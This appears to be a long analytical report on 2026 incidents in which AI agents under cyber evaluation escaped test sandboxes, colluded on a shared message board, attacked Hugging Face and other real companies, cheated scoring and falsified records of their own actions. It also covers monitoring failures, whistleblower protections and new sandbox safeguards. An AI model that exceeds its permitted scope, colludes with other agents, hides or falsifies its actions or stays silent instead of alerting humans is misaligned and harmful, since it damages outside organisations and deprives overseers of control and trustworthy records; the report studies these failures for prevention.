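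Monitoring tools raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, and responders traced both to ExploitGym. In July the responders had stronger evidence, because they found that agents were gaining control of OpenAI's own systems. They had also dealt with a compromise of the same server two weeks earlier. These differences could explain why they stopped the runs the second time, but OpenAI doesn't compare the two decisions.

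### How the test design raised the risk

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

More than 198 tasks may be impossible. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that agents cannot exploit roughly 30–40% of the target programs through the intended flaw, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks. OpenAI's version of the scoring accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so some tasks its models "solved" may have been impossible to solve in the intended way.

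METR traced the main message board to one impossible task. An agent concluded that the flaw it had to use could never give it the flag. On the evening of 8 July, it left a request for ideas on the package server, where it had noticed other agents' activity. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board and had posted over a thousand messages.

OpenAI could have identified the 198 tasks in advance from its own past results. Dropping them all would have hidden a new model's first success on a task that every earlier model had failed, which is a result evaluation teams want to see. As a compromise, OpenAI could have run them separately, with fewer agents and no shared services.

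OpenAI set different limits on how much agents could reason, some far above what its public products allow. Agents with more reasoning were more likely to join the board. Long reasoning may make a model more willing to break rules, but an agent that runs for longer also has more time to come across the board. Either effect would make long runs riskier, so the difference hardly matters to a security team.

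Only a small share of the agents took part in the attack, but OpenAI ran so many in parallel that the attack was still large. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% joined the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. The previous section's estimate of the risk from many runs assumed that one run's success does not help the next, but on the board, one agent's discovery was available to all the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

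METR and Redwood's researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read all of them themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR warns that the model made errors and may have described the agents' conduct too charitably. The number of messages is more reliable than the findings about motives because METR had the contents of the board itself.

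#### Scoring and the reason for the attack

The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would score them. Their instructions said that they would fail unless they used the intended flaw. Within hours of finding one another, they worked out how to generate correct flags without solving the tasks. Many then spent days trying to get these flags past a check on the method, but OpenAI's version of the scoring had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

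METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 100 agents it looked at that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scoring program or access to it as a reason, and 89 gave finding solutions or other agents' attempts. OpenAI's first statement had described the attack as a search for test solutions. METR did not have time to check the 100 classifications in detail, but its account better explains why agents that already had correct flags continued.

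The scoring may also have encouraged cheating more directly. An agent received the same failing grade whether it admitted that it could not solve a task or got caught cheating, according to an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises a Fortune article, reports their analysis.

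Suppose that a pass is worth 1 and any failure 0, and that cheating goes unnoticed with probability q. An agent that cheats then scores q on average, while one that admits failure scores 0, so cheating pays however small q is. If the scoring deducts a penalty c from an agent caught cheating, the average for cheating becomes

q − (1 − q)c

Admitting failure is then the better choice whenever q is below c/(1 + c). Cheating is the better choice only if it goes unnoticed more than half the time when the penalty is 1, or more than 80% of the time when the penalty is 4.

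Knox thinks this was probably one of the causes. It can't have worked through the July scores alone, because an evaluation doesn't train the model. The agents would have had to learn the habit in training under similar scoring. A penalty could also give a model more reason to hide its cheating, and many of these agents were already trying to hide theirs from the scoring program.

#### No agent raised the alarm

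Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but this rarely changed what they did. One acknowledged the problem and continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none tried. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it.

A reporting channel might therefore have helped, but this evidence suggests it would not have helped much, since even six agents account for less than 0.5% of the transcripts. Still, one report would have been enough for the security team if someone had read it and stopped the run.

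### Did staff have a reason to continue, or lack the information to stop?

If incentives explain the decisions, staff understood that the runs were dangerous but let them continue because stopping them would have harmed their own interests or the company's. A halt can delay a launch, and The New York Times reported that executives cited a release date when two employees warned them about security. OpenAI acknowledged that tightening its controls after the breach came "at the cost of research velocity".

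But several facts fit this explanation poorly. The advice of 27 June came from incident responders, not from the researchers who needed the result. The prototype had no release date to meet, although OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark in July. Above all, the message board had spoiled the scores, which were supposed to measure agents working alone. A researcher who knew about the board and cared only about the measurement would have had good reason to restart the run. The evaluation team may therefore not have known about the board, or may not have realised what it meant for the results.

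The halts of 5 and 19 July are weak evidence about staff incentives, because by then responders had found agents in control of OpenAI's own systems. Even someone with a strong incentive to continue would probably have stopped at that point.

The other explanation is that no one who could judge the information ever received it. The table shows what each group knew, according to OpenAI's accounts.

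| Group | Message board | Internet access | Takeover of the package server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, late May | Saw activity on it | Saw some cases | Had not happened yet |
| Responders, 27 June | Identified it | Not stated | Not stated; it had happened the day before |
| Leaders of the response, 5–6 July | Did not know of it | Not stated | Knew |

On this evidence, no group had all the information. Some of it seems to have been lost within incident response, as well as between research and security. Responders identified the board on 27 June, yet eight days later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know it existed.

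If OpenAI's account is accurate, missing information explains the 7 July restart well, because the leaders thought they had repaired a server and did not know that agents had been using it to work together. It explains what happened on 27 June less well, because the responders already knew enough to justify at least a pause. They may have lacked the expertise to see why cooperation between separate runs was dangerous. OpenAI says such behavior doesn't fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

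There is some reason to treat OpenAI's explanation with caution. OpenAI chose what to publish, and failing to pass on information is less embarrassing for a company than deciding to accept a known risk.

Both explanations can be true. Reporting an anomaly takes time and may delay a colleague's work, so incentives can keep staff from sharing information even if nobody decides to hide it. Familiarity could have had a similar effect, since agents had been writing files to the package server since 20 April and some staff may have seen odd activity there as normal by late June. OpenAI's accounts contain no direct evidence of either effect.

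Missing information is enough to explain the days between the restart and the breach. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI ran this test itself, after improving its monitors with knowledge of what had happened, so the result probably overstates how well they would have worked at the time. Someone also has to act on an alert. The one on 27 June pointed to a real problem, but the run continued.

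Responders also need records they can trust. In at least 96 transcripts, METR found signs that agents had falsified the record of their own actions. All the examples it saw were small tests of the falsification method. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its scoring programs and monitors use. METR found the falsified entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied, so either the monitors use a different record or the two accounts conflict. Nothing suggests that false records misled anyone on 27 June, but a responder who relied on such a transcript could wrongly conclude that a run was safe.

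### What the record cannot settle

The most important missing information is the reason for the advice of 27 June. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the fair complaint in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning by its employees. Staff messages from that day could show whether anyone mentioned the downsides of a delay, knew about the sightings in May or argued for a halt. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the advice was considered, hurried or the result of pressure to continue.

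The incentive explanation for the restart would look stronger if the person who approved it had to meet a deadline, and the information explanation would look stronger if that person had asked whether the agents could still communicate and received a wrong answer. The public accounts don't support either version.

A halt on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. It would have cut short the agents' control of the server and probably avoided the outage. But OpenAI interrupted its evaluations on 5 July, and the breach still followed within a week, because the company fixed the known flaws and restarted with the same model and a rebuilt version of the same server. A June halt followed by the same repairs would probably have ended the same way. To prevent the breach, staff would also have had to find out why the agents were cooperating and keep the tests off until they had dealt with the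 cause.

It is also unclear whether better instructions would have helped much. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. But METR's summary shows that the prompt restricted which flaw the agents could use, and one agent wrote that it had permission to attack only the target server. So at least some agents understood the limits and ignored them.

Legal proceedings may reveal more. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued the company. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough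 oversight.

The observations from May and June support part of that claim, since agents had already reached the internet and misused the package server. They don't show that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack on another company. To decide whether anyone did, the court would need to see what the internal team reported in May and what the on-call staff wrote on 27 June.

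## The warnings OpenAI staff reportedly gave, and protection for those who object

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

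### What the emails show

The reporters saw messages in which employees raised the worry about monitoring and asked about vulnerabilities in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Unnamed employees told the paper that OpenAI added no security measures after the emails, that staff had been raising similar concerns for months, and that the company brushed these aside or acted on them too slowly. The article paraphrases the executives' answer without making clear whether the reporters read it or heard about it from the employees. Its source matters because the answer is the most direct public evidence that a release date affected how OpenAI ran its tests.

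The article dates the emails only to "months before" and names neither the models nor the executives. The emails may concern tests other than ExploitGym, especially since the prototype that drove the breach had no release date. So they don't show that anyone accepted the particular risk that led to the Hugging Face breach.

The employees were still right about the general weakness, since OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers to the breach in July. OpenAI could have improved the monitoring without changing any scores, so the main drawback would have been the delay while it built the improvements and found people to answer the alerts.

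Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company took all security reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. None of the comments the paper printed disputes the executives' answer, but this is only weak evidence that the account is accurate, since companies often decline to discuss internal emails. The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. That is a reason to treat its framing with some care, but it gives little reason to doubt that the messages exist.

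Employees told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. If so, an employee who disagreed with Brockman about a test could appeal to almost nobody inside the company except Altman and the board.

### Other accounts from inside the company

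NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters story, describes warnings that began before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people said staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Most of these concerns were about theft of OpenAI's technology, but one bears directly on evaluations. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test models. Employees often modified the tools, and the changes were not always tested for security problems. A sandbox could therefore have changed since its last security check. OpenAI told Reuters that it now reviews these tools regularly, which is consistent with the three people's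 account but doesn't confirm it. Reuters and the Times may have spoken to some of the same employees, so their reports are not necessarily independent.

In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. In messages that The New York Times saw, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. One irritated message is weak evidence about a company's culture. But an employee with equally bad news, unlike Hacktron's researchers, would have had to consider how Stuckey's reaction might affect their job.

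A second outside report shows how a formal channel can fail without any hostility. In September, Patrick Wardle's team at the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. According to Wardle, the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he wrote directly to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who responded well. If internal reports are handled the same way, a senior researcher with many contacts will get an answer sooner than a new engineer who has only the official form.

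*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* gives a more favourable picture of OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote it to the company's safety oversight bodies a week after OpenAI fired them. They say that until that week staff could raise safety concerns, disagree openly and draw on outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the breach, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe.

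This doesn't contradict the Times's sources, because a company can let its staff speak freely and still not act on what they say. In the letter, the three say the dismissals have now made colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that if conduct that was normal last month can get someone fired, everyone else has to guess what is allowed. The letter gives only their side of the dismissals, so it is better evidence of how the firings looked to people doing safety work than of why OpenAI made them.

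### From exit agreements to whistleblower law

In 2024 the dispute was about what staff could say after they left OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher. To keep nearly $2 million in vested equity, meaning shares he had already earned, he had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused. After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI told former staff that it would not take back vested equity and dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

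That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained about broad confidentiality agreements and a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal.

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, with an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation for reports made in good faith. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from the same month ruled out non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It also let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy. That process may not have covered an engineer who thought a sandbox was too weak but could not point to a rule it broke.

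California partly closed the legal gap with SB 53, which it enacted in September 2025. The law prohibits developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for a disclosure, or silencing them by contract. It has three important limits:

- It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluation researcher probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the package server might not.
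- The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The disclosure must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a covered role who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on the list.

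Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. If a dismissed employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

No equivalent federal law exists. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability or a violation.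 Violations include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, even if the danger is not illegal. Whistleblowers would have six years to bring a claim, but the bill offers no financial reward like those the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay for reports of securities fraud.

If the bill does not pass before a new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and seem eager to investigate technology companies. Grassley, a Republican, will therefore lose the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill could survive the change because it has sponsors from both parties, but they would have to find time for it among many other plans for AI.

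### What an employee who objects can do

An employee who thinks a test is unsafe has roughly six options. The table lists them by how far they usually depart from the ordinary working relationship.

| Step | Protection | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the team | Company policy, and SB 53 if the danger is catastrophic and the listener has authority | The people who need the result judge the objection |
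| Use an internal channel | The same, with anonymity | Colleagues on a small team can often guess who reported |
| Go to the board | Company policy, and possibly SB 53 | Goes over managers' heads, and directors rarely know the details of a test |
| Go to a regulator | SB 53, or California's general whistleblower law if the employee suspects illegal conduct | An investigation takes months |
| Refuse to take part | California's general law, only if the work would be illegal | Possible dismissal, and a colleague can run the test instead |
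| Resign | None needed to leave, and OpenAI has promised not to take back vested equity | Loss of salary, unvested shares and any influence over the next test |

Telling the team and refusing to take part are the only steps quick enough to affect a run that is already under way. Telling the team is also the only step that takes the objection to the people who know the set-up, and they can sometimes fix the problem the same day. But if the team's default is to continue, the objector bears the burden of proof.

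An anonymous channel better protects an employee's identity but makes a technical objection harder to settle. Someone has to ask which network route looked open and how the employee noticed it, and the answers may reveal who wrote the report. A channel that lets both sides exchange messages without names would help, but not much if only two people had access to the logs.

Board members are better placed to change policy than to assess technical security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, sent some directors a memo in 2023 about the risk of Chinese infiltration, after an outsider had broken into the company's Slack channels. But according to NDTV, it was not until August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, that the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. The breach seems to have led within weeks to a change that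 years of internal warnings had not produced, although several other pressures on the company were also growing.

Some employees leave so that they can speak. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, later wrote that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years and published an essay in The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his argument that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge, while fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering plan for failures in advance. His resignation made the argument public, but it also removed one of its supporters from the company. Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but the pace of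 work made that next to impossible.

Collective objections spread the risk among the people who object. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. But an objection to a particular sandbox may come from the only two engineers who understand it, and they can't easily gather signatures from people who have never seen it.

### Why proof of retaliation is difficult

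A dismissed employee has to show that the dismissal was connected to the objection, and the company will usually give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that coworkers who can't tell either may keep quiet.

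The stopping formula can roughly estimate how much legal protection would affect an engineer's decision to halt a run. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a halt cost the engineer $100,000 and a breach cost her $500,000, so she halted only when the chance of a breach exceeded 20%. Suppose that $60,000 of the $100,000 comes from a 10% chance of a dismissal that would cost her $600,000, and the other $40,000 comes from a missed deadline and annoyed colleagues. If a court would compensate her fully for the dismissal, but she had only a 30% chance of proving retaliation, the law would reduce her expected cost of halting by 0.1 × 0.3 × $600,000, or $18,000, to $82,000. Her threshold would then fall from 20% to about 16%.

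Even if she could always prove it, her threshold would fall only to 8%, compared with 0.4% for the company, because courts don't compensate people for their colleagues' annoyance. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof raises her chance of winning, which lowers her threshold towards 8%. Managers would have to lower it further, for instance by moving a deadline when someone stops a run in good faith.

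### A disagreement that breaks no law

Most objections to a test set-up are about ordinary engineering. One person thinks the package server is too exposed, another thinks the risk is acceptable, and no law settles who is right. A responder at OpenAI who wanted to pause the ExploitGym run on 27 June could have relied on the catastrophic-risk provision of SB 53 only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the agents' activity created a danger of more than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The invented breach in the stopping example, put at $250 million including all outside harm, is a quarter of that dollar threshold. The provision therefore might not have protected an employee who correctly predicted a breach of that size.

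SB 53's other ground for protection is more useful, because the law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promises that someone will try to reach the internet from inside every sandbox before a test, skipping that check may violate the law, and an employee in a covered role who reports it is protected. Writing pre-run review into a published framework would turn some disagreements into questions of compliance. But it would also give the company a reason to keep its promises vague, and engineers would still disagree about risks that no rule mentions.

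The federal bill would cover more cases because its definition of a violation sets no threshold of deaths or damage. But the responder would still need to identify a specific danger to public safety when the known activity was inside OpenAI's own network. The bill's other category, security vulnerabilities, concerns lapses that could let outsiders hack or steal AI technology, which fits the complaints about theft in the Reuters story well. A sandbox flaw might count as a vulnerability if outsiders could use it to steal the technology, but fit the definition much less well if it only allowed a model to escape.

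These laws also wouldn't have solved the problem raised by the two employees in the Times report, who complained that their emails changed nothing. The article doesn't say that anyone punished them. A law against retaliation makes it safer to send such an email but doesn't require the recipient to address it. SB 53's monthly updates come closest to such a requirement, but they apply only to reports on the grounds the law covers, and a month is far too long for a test that runs for days.

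A company could handle the ordinary case with an internal rule that a named person outside the evaluation team must answer each written objection, with reasons, before a run starts or continues. The evaluation team would lose some time to weak objections, so the answer would need a short deadline, perhaps a few hours. An executive could still go ahead to meet a release date, but would have to put that reason in writing under their own name.

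## Tests run with a contractor: Irregular, Anthropic, Google and Meta

A rule that managers must answer objections helps only if someone knows enough to object. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew until late July 2026 that their supposedly offline test machines were connected to the internet. By then, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, as had models that OpenAI, Google and Meta were testing with Irregular.

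### How the companies divided the work

Irregular, a firm based in Tel Aviv, designed the scenarios, named the fictional companies in them and ran the machines. Anthropic supplied models without their usual classifiers and monitors. It also supplied the prompt, in which it stated that there was no internet access, although Irregular controlled the network.

Anthropic blames both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding". The first would mean that Irregular tried to keep the machines offline and made a mistake, while the second could mean that it left them online because it thought Anthropic expected that. Irregular says the access was unintentional. But *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that these evaluations typically had internet access and that Irregular and the laboratories had not fully agreed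 on procedures. If that is right, an engineer at Irregular could have seen the open connection and thought it was normal, and somebody had to compare the network with Anthropic's prompt to find the fault.

Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It adds that both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* admits that a background check on one fictional company's name missed a real website with the same name. Irregular also promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with its clients.

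Irregular argues that the intrusions were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and because ordinary security monitors flag almost everything in a test where the model's job is to attack. That is a fair point about recognising a misdirected attack, but the open connection was much easier to find. It was presumably there in every run that used the faulty set-up, so one attempt to reach an outside address before the first run would have revealed it. A rate of 1 in 10,000 also isn't reassuring, because Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a release.

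In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A test range full of fictional companies can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real, and the contractor's machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. The danger was to outsiders, and a company protecting its own models and data can easily overlook them.

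### The four Anthropic incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises. Three were single runs and the fourth consisted of four runs against the same target.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | Continued after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Downloaded one company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise |
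| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's systems | Eventually realised the target was real, and stopped |

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even someone who checked the logs only every few hours would have had several chances to stop it.

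On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The same day, it found transcripts suggesting that Claude had done so, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations before confirming any intrusion. OpenAI's on-call staff had advised differently on 27 June, but Anthropic's decision was easier because the Hugging Face breach had just shown what could follow.

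By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. Notice within three days, including a weekend, is quick for a normal security disclosure, but Irregular was also running tests for other laboratories, and a warning on Friday 24 July would have let it check those tests sooner.

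Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts in its first search, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The missed runs included the Opus 4.6 incident from January, so the problem had existed for at least six months, about twice as long as the first report suggested.

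Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This does not rule out milder cases, and Claude was judging other Claude models. Finding the four known incidents is some evidence that the method works, but a stronger test would use cases unknown to the people who built the search.

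Better records would have made much of this searching unnecessary. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", like the records software companies keep when they change a live system. It would show which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed. With such records, Irregular could have listed every run that used the faulty set-up. Testing contracts usually define the targets and stopping conditions, but they are written on the assumption that the environment works as both parties think.

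### How the other cases came to light

None of the laboratories has reported noticing an intrusion in Irregular's tests while it was happening. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic's search, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July. Without the breach, these incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

| Company | Incidents | How it found out | When it confirmed them publicly |
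|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four, the earliest in January | Its own searches in July and August | 30 July and 9 September, on its own initiative |
| Meta | One | Irregular told it | 5 August, after a press report that day |
| Google | Three, in May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September, after questions from a newspaper |

OpenAI disclosed its own case on 4 August. An OpenAI model attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). This was separate from the Hugging Face breach, and the model did not have to escape from anything.

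Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone attributing the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Meta's contractor. Stone's statement didn't mention whether Meta had checked the test environment itself. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, then broke into another company's service. Stone said Meta would publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts. The Information had reported the case earlier that day. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*, it also reported that the model had altered the victim's internal environment. Anthropic, which took responsibility for its own part, later found sandbox misconfigurations in its internal evaluations too, so replacing the contractor would not have removed this kind of error. Models had used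 those misconfigurations but had not compromised anything outside.

Google took the longest to speak publicly. In May, its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies, one of which had the same name as the fictional target. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google chose not to publish because no damage had occurred, and that it compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers report security weaknesses to the organisations that have them. The comparison is weak because these three companies had not agreed to be tested, whereas a company that offers a bug bounty invites testing and sets rules for it.

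Google also told The Wall Street Journal that it did not count the incidents as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), because Gemini stopped when it identified the systems as real. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini stopped in all three cases. That is encouraging, but it had already gained access to the systems by then. Google has said only that the version involved wasn't the latest, so outsiders can't check how reliably it stops.

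Even if nobody suffered damage, Google's silence kept other laboratories from learning in July that the same faulty set-up had affected another developer's model. That information would have suggested a common problem rather than a few unlucky runs.

#### Irregular's account

On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular's own account, published later that month, traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and describes the public disclosures as "not materially separate incidents". The account focuses on the fictional company that shared its name with a real website.

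This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each involved a different scenario and only one resulted from a shared name. A common fault in the network could explain all three, but Irregular does not say how many scenarios had it. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made the similar point in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several incidents with one cause are still several incidents. He also noticed that Irregular gives three explanations for the shared name: human error, an obscure website that its check did not find, and the general risk that someone registers a matching name after the test is designed. Rechecking names before each run would reliably solve only the last problem.

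Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented publicly. Irregular's spokesperson later confirmed that the Gemini incidents involved the same security issues. Readers in August therefore had good reason to think, wrongly, that they knew about every affected laboratory.

### Anthropic's pause and its conditions for outside testers

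Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July. It resumed internal ones after a brief pause and external ones by 31 August. During the external pause, it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test or reach the internet unexpectedly, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. It also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes.

Anthropic admits that before the incidents it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it follows internally too. For a cyber evaluation in the partner's own environment, they amount to the following procedure:

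1. **Seal the sandbox.** By default, the only outside connection is to the model's own interface, and the access keys stay outside the environment. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.
2. **Verify the configuration** before every evaluation begins.
3. **Have the model probe the sandbox.** It analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. Humans supervise closely, and the probing takes place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
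4. **Confirm that each task is solvable** in principle.
5. **Write the scope as instructions.** The prompt lists targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. It says "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".
6. **Monitor every run live.** A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the run leaves its scope, the monitor alerts a human and ends the exercise.

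The fifth step addresses a problem that the old prompt created. If a prompt makes a false claim about the environment, the model has a reason to treat real systems as fake, whereas an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

| Condition | Incidents it would probably have caught | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed and verified network | All of them, including Google's and Meta's | Each intrusion needed the open connection |
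| Supervised probing | All of them, if testers probed the same set-up | The way out was already open |
| Solvable tasks | The research model's, and possibly those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | The research model turned to outside systems when it could not reach its target |
| Scope as instructions | Opus 4.7's, and possibly Google's | Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw signs that it lacked permission |
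| Live monitoring | At least Anthropic's first three | Anthropic's new live monitors caught this behavior reliably in its own tests |

Verification would have been enough in these cases, and it probably takes the least work of the six conditions. The others matter more when nobody knows about the flaw, as with OpenAI's rebuilt package server, where only probing or live monitoring would have had a reasonable chance of catching the agents' escape.

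The new prompt might not have been enough for Mythos 5. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations, including a task that could only be solved outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to attack outsiders or leave its sandbox. In July, Anthropic had thought that a clear scope would likely have kept Claude off the internet. Its later results support that view for Opus 4.7, but much less for Mythos 5.

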